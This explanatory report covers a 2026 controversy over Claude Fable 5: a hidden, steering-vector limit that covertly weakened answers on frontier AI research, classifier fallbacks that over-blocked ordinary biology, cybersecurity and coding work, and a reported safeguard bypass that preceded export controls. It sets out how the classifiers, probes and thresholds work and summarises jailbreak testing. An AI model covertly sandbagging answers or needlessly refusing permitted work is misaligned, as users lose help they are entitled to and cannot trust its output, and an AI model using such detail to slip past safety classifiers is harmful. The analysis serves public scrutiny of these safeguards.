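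Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI-research requests, as it did for cybersecurity and biology. If hiding a safeguard made it much stronger, Anthropic would presumably have hidden its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons first. Judging by its apology, Anthropic hid the limits because visible safeguards take time to make robust and it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. That was a real constraint, but Anthropic could instead have delayed the release or accepted more false positives, which it did a day later.

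### Errors that nobody could report

When Anthropic made the limit visible, it directed users who saw a fallback to a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API requests, and said that their reports helped it tune the classifiers. Someone who didn't know that the limit had been applied couldn't have reported it. A researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the prompt, the data or the difficulty of the problem instead.

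In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov observed that the estimate of 0.03 per cent measured how often the safeguard would act, not how often it would act on the wrong person. At that rate, it would flag 300 requests in a million. If only 30 of those came from companies building frontier models, nine in ten would be mistakes, but the published figure would be the same as if 290 did. The estimate was also Anthropic's own, and mkotlikov pointed out that no customer could reproduce it.

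Anthropic could reply that a narrower safeguard makes fewer mistakes in total, so a narrow hidden limit with no complaints process might harm fewer people than a broader visible one with a good process. That may have been true at launch, but it becomes less likely over time because Anthropic doesn't receive the reports that would help it find mistakes, and nobody outside the company would notice if the classifier gradually began to cover more subjects.

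Anthropic kept the restriction after making it visible, and its classifiers for newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, also cover frontier LLM development. Anthropic's help pages list this category, along with biology and distillation, among those with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but this only compares its classifiers with one another. Customers pay for requests that Anthropic blocks in this category or in biology, even if the model hasn't written anything yet. They would need the actual rates to judge how often they are paying for requests blocked by mistake.

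### How many requests a tester would need

Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding the hidden limit by chance. Suppose that it affects a proportion p of requests and that a tester draws n requests at random from all the traffic. The probability that none of them is affected is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.0003 and n at 1,000, this comes to about 0.74. The tester has a 74 per cent chance of drawing no affected request at all. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one, the tester needs n to be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05:

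n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000

Cost would not have been the main obstacle. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens. If each request used 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, 10,000 requests would cost about $1,100.

However, the calculation overstates a customer's chance of detecting the limit, because customers can test only their own requests, not a sample of all Anthropic's traffic. Anthropic expected the effects to fall mostly on fewer than one organisation in a thousand, so a law firm could send a million contracts to Fable 5 without encountering the limit. If every organisation sent the same number of requests and all the affected requests came from exactly 0.1 per cent of organisations, the limit would apply to 30 per cent of those organisations' requests and to none of anyone else's.

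Targeted testing would require far fewer requests. A tester could ask about pretraining pipelines and chip design, which the system card gives as examples. If the classifier flagged half of these questions, five would have a 97 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. But to recognise which of the five answers had been weakened, the tester would need to know what Fable 5 could do without the limit.

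If the unrestricted model solved 80 per cent of a set of training problems and the limited one solved 60 per cent (both rates are invented), a standard statistical test would need about 80 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Ordinary customers could test Fable 5 but had no unrestricted version to compare it with, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has the same weights, only to vetted partners. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 wouldn't show whether Fable 5 was limited, because even a limited Fable 5 might do better.

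The tester could instead word the same problem in two ways, once as part of building a frontier model and once as a classroom exercise. A consistent gap between the answers would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because models often adapt their answers to the apparent audience. And if the classifier caught both wordings, a limit could exist without producing a gap.

### Safety research and the cost of suspicion

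Much AI safety research uses the same tools as research on making models more capable. Studying how to make a model safer during pretraining requires building a pretraining pipeline, and studying a model's internal workings requires running and modifying it. Lambert, who describes his work on open models as an effort to help the transition to powerful AI go well, wrote that he could not trust the best available model to help with that work.

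Anthropic's examples suggest a narrower target than many critics feared. Large-scale training infrastructure and chip design are remote from most academic safety work, and Anthropic said in the rewritten section that its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research. But Anthropic did not publish the definition the classifier applied, so researchers whose work was near the boundary could not know whether the limits covered it.

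That uncertainty can do damage even when the classifier is accurate. If 0.03 per cent of requests trigger a limit but people worry about it in 3 per cent, thezvi argued, the worry does more harm than the limit. In thezvi's view, a visible fallback would be less disruptive even if it applied to ten times as many requests, because at worst the user knowingly gets an answer from Opus 4.8. The 3 per cent figure was hypothetical, but the argument holds as long as users suspect a limit more often than one is applied. That seems very likely once a company has announced that some answers will be worse and won't say which ones.

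### The commercial motive

Anthropic sells access to its models and competes with the companies whose work it was restricting. Goldman reported that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. In Interconnects, Lambert charged that the "safety" measure was far more about protecting the company's position, and Ball made a similar point in a remark about monopoly.

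Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow. The company's account of its own extensive use of Mythos 5 supports the first part of his objection. In a post that Fortune quoted, Howard proposed instead that the laboratory with the top model agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but a competitor could use the top model to build a better one. Still, his proposal would have placed some of the burden on Anthropic, whereas the policy it chose burdened only other people.

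The safety reason could have been sincere even if the limit also benefited Anthropic commercially, since a company that believed its rivals were careless would want to slow them down. thezvi also thought it legitimate for Anthropic to stop competitors from building on its product. The limit's scope is better evidence of its purpose. Anthropic said it was concerned about developers whose safeguards didn't match the risks, but it limited requests by subject, so a competitor with stricter safeguards than Anthropic's would have received the same weakened answers as a careless one. Exempting developers who could show good safeguards would have fitted the stated reason more closely, but Anthropic would have had to inspect its rivals to do so.

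Neither motive required secrecy. A visible fallback also denies competitors the stronger model, so the commercial objection survived the reversal.

### The passage on sandbagging in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude sets out the values the company tries to train into its models. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, quotes a passage asking Claude to help as well as it can or to make any shortfall clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately performing below its ability). Forethought considered it plausible that the hidden limit violated this commitment.

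Users want to know that a poor answer from Claude was an honest attempt at a good one. They lose that assurance if Anthropic can reduce the model's ability on selected requests with a steering vector. A defender could argue that the constitution describes how the model should choose to behave, and that a steered model has not chosen to hold back because Anthropic limited it from outside. That may be consistent with the constitution's wording, but users could then learn from the training commitment only how the model would behave if the provider did not intervene.

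thezvi offered a different defence, that every AI company suppresses some kinds of answer in ways users can't see. Training makes models avoid sexual or violent material, for example, and companies don't always know what else it has inhibited. But such training usually affects all users alike, which lets them compare experiences and lets outsiders test for it. A limit that depends on a classifier can apply to one customer and spare the next.

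Many critics called the policy "sabotage", which overstates what Anthropic had described. Withholding skill from an answer is different from planting errors in it, and the company had said that Claude would still try to help. But a user who received a weakened answer couldn't verify that it contained no planted errors. Anthropic itself treats covert interference with research as a danger, and its system card assesses the risk that Claude might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI developers. The company counts the restriction on frontier development as a mitigation of that risk, because rivals would have less reason to use Fable 5 for such work.

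### Whether disclosure in the system card was enough

Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit in plain terms in a public document on the day of the release. The company said that the safeguard would not be visible, named the methods and estimated its reach. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. OpenAI, by comparison, had said nothing in advance about switching models in Codex.

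Anthropic's choice to disclose the limit counts in its favour, because the sampling example suggests that outsiders might never have found it. But the public punished Anthropic for something it had volunteered, so another company could conclude that it would be safer to say nothing. An employee might then reveal the limit later, when the company could no longer claim to have been open about it.

But Anthropic put the disclosure where few customers would read it. In the launch post, it made a promise about notices and then listed the areas that the classifiers covered, and a reader would naturally assume the list was complete. Even customers who read page 13 learned only that some answers would be weaker, not whether theirs were. Disclosing a policy lets the public argue about it, as happened in June, but a customer deciding whether to rely on an answer needs a notice with that answer.

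Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described the statement as "tucked away". Moving it to the launch post would not have weakened security, because potential attackers could already read the system card. The arguments for secrecy support hiding the moment a safeguard acts and the exact wording that triggers it, but not making the safeguard's existence hard to discover.

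### Pledges and specifications for the whole system

Forethought drew from the episode the general lesson that a provider can change a model's behaviour while it is running, for particular requests or people, without changing its published specification. Developers publish these specifications, such as Claude's constitution, to describe how they train their models to behave. A model trained to be impartial could start favouring a company or government whenever a classifier detected a certain topic. A provider could apply the change to a single political party or person, and withdraw it just as quickly. Forethought also worried that once companies had built the means to do this, governments might press them to use it, as governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

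These cases are hypothetical, and Forethought doesn't claim that any company has done such things. The Fable 5 episode shows only that the technical means exist and that a major developer was willing to use them for a purpose it considered justified.

Forethought's first proposal is that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under particular conditions. Employees who discovered such an intervention could then reasonably blow the whistle, as they could if the company violated its model specification.

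Whether the pledge would have prevented the Fable 5 limit depends on what "undisclosed" means, because Anthropic had disclosed the policy but not each use of it. Forethought anticipates part of this problem by asking for a standard for how prominent disclosure must be, so that a company could not satisfy the pledge with a little-noticed section of a model card. But a company could announce a policy prominently and still not tell users when it affected an answer. To rule this out, the pledge would have to require a notice with each affected answer. This stricter pledge would also cover milder practices, such as the instructions Anthropic adds when it suspects spam.

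The second proposal is to extend the model specification to everything that shapes an answer. A company could declare that its existing specification applies to the deployed product as well as the model, or it could publish a separate "system spec" describing how the whole product behaves. For Fable 5, such a document would have had to cover the model, the classifiers, the added instructions, the steering vectors and any add-on weights. Anthropic would then have had to either remove the sandbagging passage or abandon the hidden limit before the release, because the document would have contradicted itself if it included both.

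A company could write a system specification without giving attackers much help. It could disclose that it restricts requests about training frontier models, how it handles those requests and whether it notifies the user, while keeping the classifier's thresholds and training examples confidential. Readers would still have to trust that the document was accurate. Forethought concedes that voluntary pledges offer rather weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually. Until then, enforcement would depend mostly on employees, and only those with access to the production system would be likely to notice a breach.

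When Forethought made these proposals, it wrote that AI companies had not clearly pledged to avoid such interventions. The promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made after their own controversies are much narrower. Anthropic promised to show users every fallback for frontier AI development, and OpenAI promised not to switch models silently in Codex. Either company could keep its promise and still weaken answers on other subjects without telling anyone.

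## Claude Fable 5's visible fallbacks and their false positives

After the June backlash, Anthropic moved requests about frontier AI development into the visible fallback system that already covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation on Fable 5. Users see a notice that a weaker model has answered, but they can't tell whether the classifier flagged their request correctly, and in most cases it probably didn't.

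### What happens to a flagged request

How often users encounter fallbacks depends on the field. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic warns of high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though Fable 5 can help with routine security work. It also says a large fraction of dual-use biology requests may fall back.

One flag can affect later answers, because the message that caused the fallback stays in the conversation and may set off the classifier again if the user switches back to Fable 5. Anthropic suggests editing that message before retrying. Users can report a mistaken flag, but in the meantime they have to reword the request or accept the Opus answer.

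Developers have more to set up. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained on launch day that every API request had to include its own fallback setting, because no account-wide switch existed. Anthropic later added a default setting that picks a recommended model for each category. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses name the fallback model correctly but lack the marker that normally records a switch, so a developer who counts only markers will undercount fallbacks. The API also returns a blocked request as a successful response, so ordinary error monitoring misses it.

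At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for such blocks in some categories, including biology. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked biology request of 10,000 tokens costs ten cents, and the customer pays separately for the Opus answer. Anthropic gives a credit for the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

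The model that takes over depends on the subject and has changed since June. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the fallbacks for the two newer Opus models.

| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
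| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 across the board, so users now lose less than they did in June when Fable 5 falls back on a biology request, even if the classifier is wrong. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 also falls back on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5 and has classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A toxicologist who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 gets a stronger model for most purposes, but many of their toxicology questions will still fall back to Opus 5.

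### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic published its method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The method started with two lists of rules in plain English, one describing content to block and the other content to allow. The paper calls these lists a constitution, but they are separate from the document that sets out Claude's values. For chemical weapons, the blocked content included purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content included explaining high-school chemistry.

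A language model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests and answers covering each rule. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and added harmless requests. They trained two classifiers on this data, one to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers. Because the training data comes from the rules, Anthropic can change what a classifier blocks by rewriting the rules, generating new examples, and retraining it.

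A classifier scores each request, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a request is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives.

A classifier can therefore block a harmless user either because it misjudged the request or because the rules cover the user's profession. If the rules block virology, a classifier that stops a vaccine researcher is working as intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes false positives as cases where a classifier fires on "out-of-scope content", so blocking the vaccine researcher wouldn't count as one. Anthropic could report a low false-positive rate in biology while turning away many legitimate biologists.

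### The safety margin

Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the classifier.

Anthropic has published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into categories. It intends to block all requests for help with harms such as ransomware or the sabotage of a water supply. It also blocks what it calls high-risk dual-use work, including penetration testing, until it can better limit such help to people it knows are legitimate. Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding software flaws that other models can already find, should often get through, but Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of it. Debugging and installing security patches count as benign, and any blocks on them are likely to be false positives.

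The margin covers mostly low-risk work and some benign work. Blocking a request to find a flaw does little good by itself if other models can find the same flaw, since an attacker can use one of them. But it helps indirectly, because a harmful request disguised as low-risk work is then more likely to be blocked too.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow kind of request, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the probably harmless material in the margin. Anthropic's confidence in Fable 5 rests partly on this margin, but it also means that users get weaker answers to some ordinary questions. At the start of July, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

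### What the published tests found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first version of these classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the classifiers would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, which made them unusable in practice.

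A revised version, trained on a narrower set of rules about chemical weapons, blocked 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model on its own. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. These results are less certain than the first set because the researchers tested the revised version with automated attacks instead of paid human attackers, and measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations. False positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

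By January 2026, screening took much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads requests and answers together instead of checking them separately, because attackers had learned to disguise each half so that it looked harmless alone. It screens every exchange with a linear probe, which takes little computation, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a full classifier.

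The probe reuses the activations that the model computes anyway while writing its answer. If h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the number b come from training, the probe's score is:

z = w · h + b

A high score suggests harmful content. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

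final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of requests to the second classifier. The whole system used 3.5 per cent as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers. Claude Opus 5 has a similar two-step check for cybersecurity, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, so its false-positive rate cannot have been much above that. The previous generation refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, according to a table by Cunningham and colleagues, so the new system refuses about a third less. They compare the new figure with the 0.38 per cent from 2025 instead, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold.

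In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons in substantial detail. Attackers had found 13 such weaknesses in the previous generation, in 695,000 attempts. The new system is probably stronger, but a single discovery is weak evidence. At the old rate, attackers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

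None of these error rates can be applied to Fable 5, because its classifiers cover cybersecurity and a large part of biology, while the research classifiers looked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks on the cyber safeguards had produced no universal jailbreak, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The post was much less specific about harmless requests, giving only the share of sessions in which a classifier intervened.

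### Why most flags are wrong

Classifiers for misuse have the same difficulty as ChatGPT's detector for distress: when the thing they look for is rare, most flags are wrong. Suppose that users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and flags 2 per cent of the rest. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

Correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95

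False flags: 0.02 × 9,999,900 ≈ 200,000

Only about one flag in 2,100 is correct. If the provider cuts false positives by 85 per cent without missing any more harmful requests, about 30,000 false flags remain, and one flag in about 317 is correct. That spares 170,000 harmless requests, but a request that still gets flagged is almost certainly harmless. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 105,000.

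The share of flags that are correct depends on how rare the harmful requests are. Someone trying to distil a model may send thousands of requests, so a larger share of distillation flags could be correct. People asking for help with a biological weapon should be extremely rare among the millions asking about their health or homework.

A flag is therefore a poor reason to punish anyone. A fallback is a fairly proportionate response, since the harmless users, who are the majority of those flagged, still get an answer. Charging for the blocked request is harder to defend. Anthropic cites low false positive rates in the categories concerned, but a classifier that flags only a tiny share of harmless requests can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

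### "Less than 5% of sessions"

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5 per cent of sessions. A session can contain one request or hundreds. If each request has the same chance, q, of being flagged, and a session contains n requests, then the share of sessions with at least one flag is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For that share to reach 5 per cent, q would have to be 5 per cent if every session had one request, about 0.26 per cent if sessions had 20, and about 0.05 per cent if they had 100. So the published figure is compatible with rates per request that differ by a factor of 100. Flags also cluster in practice, because a subject that sets off the classifier once tends to come up again in the same conversation.

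The average also doesn't show who is affected. If biologists and security specialists accounted for 4 per cent of sessions and met a fallback in 90 per cent of them, while everyone else met one in 1 per cent, the overall figure would be 4.6 per cent and Anthropic's statement would be true. A lawyer could then use Fable 5 for a month without noticing the safeguards that leave a biologist hardly able to use it.

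Anthropic disclosed this unevenness in the launch post, which said that Fable 5 would fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. But the only rate in the post was the 5 per cent figure, which predates the July classifier that flags more coding requests. That average could also fall without the classifier becoming more accurate, because biologists who give up on Fable 5 stop contributing sessions. Customers would learn more from fallback rates per request, separated by subject and type of work, and it is hard to see how these would help an attacker.

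### The biology update of August 2026

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules over several weeks to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now answers more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks.

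Fable 5 still falls back to Opus 5 on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and says it wants to serve users in those fields through verified access instead. Its post uses captopril to illustrate the difficulty. Scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

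If Anthropic's test requests resembled real ones, about six in seven of the biology fallbacks users had seen since June were for requests that the company later allowed Fable 5 to answer. Most of the blocking in those two months would therefore have come from the safety margin. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives.

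The 85 per cent is also an average, so a medical student might see the fallbacks almost disappear while a toxicologist sees no change. Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one. It said only that it had verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. A provider can reduce false positives, and therefore fallbacks, either by making a classifier better at telling requests apart or by letting more of them through. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. That is plausible after a rewrite of the rules, but it could only be confirmed by comparing how many harmful requests each classifier misses.

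### How fallbacks affected independent tests

Independent testers had trouble measuring how good Fable 5 was because some of the answers they scored came from Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results from June. Anthropic's own tests had the same problem. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reported that a fifth of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, fell back partway through. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has figures for the version released in September.

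| Model | Benchmark | Share refused or passed to an Opus model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
| Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench | 20.9% of attempts |
| Fable 5 | Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| Fable 5 | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8.6% of tasks |
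| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 74.4% of tasks |

The two Terminal-Bench figures come from different testers, so they don't show that Anthropic's safeguards became more precise between June and September.

Testers could count the answers from Opus 4.8 or treat every refusal by Fable 5 as a failure, and on some tests this choice greatly changed the model's ranking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI ranked Fable 5 second with a score of 93.18 per cent when it counted Opus 4.8's answers. Counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56 per cent and dropped the model to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change made almost no difference (75.14 against 74.92 per cent), presumably because few of its tasks involve restricted subjects.

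Claude Code recorded each switch between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers who used it had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6 per cent of those in which Opus 4.8 took part.

Leaving out the fallbacks doesn't show the stronger model's ability either. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on the 262 tasks of SRE Bench, and an Opus model helped with 195 of them. (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The score was 22.90 per cent, or 60 tasks, when successes with help counted, and 10.69 per cent, or 28 tasks, when every task with help counted as a failure. Fable 5.1 worked alone on only 67 tasks, so its 28 successes give a rate of about 42 per cent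 on those. That isn't a fair measure of its ability, since the tasks that the classifiers didn't flag may have been easier than the rest.

The safeguards also made Anthropic's comparisons harder to interpret. According to LLM Stats, the launch table gave Mythos 5's scores on cyber and biology tests, including 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 scored about 40 per cent. The Anthropic system card says that Fable 5 scores like Opus 4.8 wherever its classifiers trigger. A customer who looked only at the table could have expected Fable 5 to score nearly twice as high on ExploitBench as it would.

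The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations for a different reason. Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

DeepLearning.AI concluded that the safeguards had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. A score without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use, and a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them. This is manageable for customers, who get the same mixture of Fable and Opus answers as the testers. A blended score is a reasonable guide for them if the tester publishes the date and the fallback rate with it. The problem is more serious for anyone outside Anthropic trying to judge how dangerous the underlying model is, because the classifiers block the tests that matter most for that judgment.

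In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 refused almost every question about biology or cybersecurity, even though graduate-level exam questions are about as clearly harmless as science questions can be. This result is better evidence of how broad the classifiers' blocks were in June than Anthropic's average over sessions, and it came from outside the company.

### Releasing early with broad blocks

Anthropic could have delayed Fable 5's release until its classifiers were more precise. It said users would then have waited weeks or months longer for the model, and the timing supports that estimate, since the biology update came 59 days after launch.

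Early release did little harm to the people whose requests the classifiers blocked. A biologist whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in June would have been using that model anyway without Fable 5. Everyone whose work lay outside the restricted subjects got a better model two months sooner. Biologists did have to put up with interruptions, and some may have paid for a subscription expecting more, but a later release would not have given them a better tool for biology in the meantime. The argument is weaker now that customers pay for some blocked requests, because a false positive can leave them worse off than if they had chosen the Opus model from the start.

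Anthropic can also loosen a broad block later, but it can't take back help it has already given an attacker. In biology, where the worst outcome could be catastrophic, this is a strong reason to start by blocking too much. How much extra blocking is justified depends on what it catches. In the illustration above, the broad classifier flags 170,000 more harmless requests than the narrow one, and each gets a weaker answer. Stopping one more harmful request might justify those weaker answers if the request concerned a pandemic virus, but it wouldn't if the request concerned a software flaw that several other models could find.

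The same reasoning would favour a narrower margin in low-risk cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic's classifiers changed in the opposite direction, flagging more routine coding from July 2026 and far less everyday biology from August. Nobody outside the company can tell whether either change was worthwhile without figures for the harmful requests that each caught or missed.

Waiting would have had one clear advantage for safety, which is that testers would have had more months to find weaknesses in the classifiers before malicious users could. Anyone who got past the classifiers would reach the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. Broad blocks make that harder, but they had not been in public use before Fable 5 went on sale, and the UK's institute had already made progress against them in a short test.

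## The bypass report that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government then placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra classifier.

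### From Amazon's report to the suspension

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

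The framework therefore didn't exist yet when Fable 5 came out, but sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch date several times and heard no objection.

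Amazon promptly notified Anthropic of the bypass, Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised it on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

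Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

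### Why a rule about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order therefore covered foreigners inside the United States, including tourists and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

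Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address indicates a user's location rather than their nationality. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Suspending the models for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

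The Commerce Department has often sent companies confidential letters requiring a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

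The legal basis was weak in two ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That rule doesn't account for restricting a customer in Canada. It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred.

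Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that giving access amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign laboratories can distil the model. But the deemed-export rule exempts software in the form that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing that software an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to the model one.

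Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### How serious the bypass was

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why he thought the restrictions were necessary, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment, so the government's case comes mainly from unnamed officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites administration officials whose account is much more alarming than Anthropic's. They said the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If that was true, anyone with a subscription could have used them.

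According to Anthropic, the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company gave the same problems to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution.

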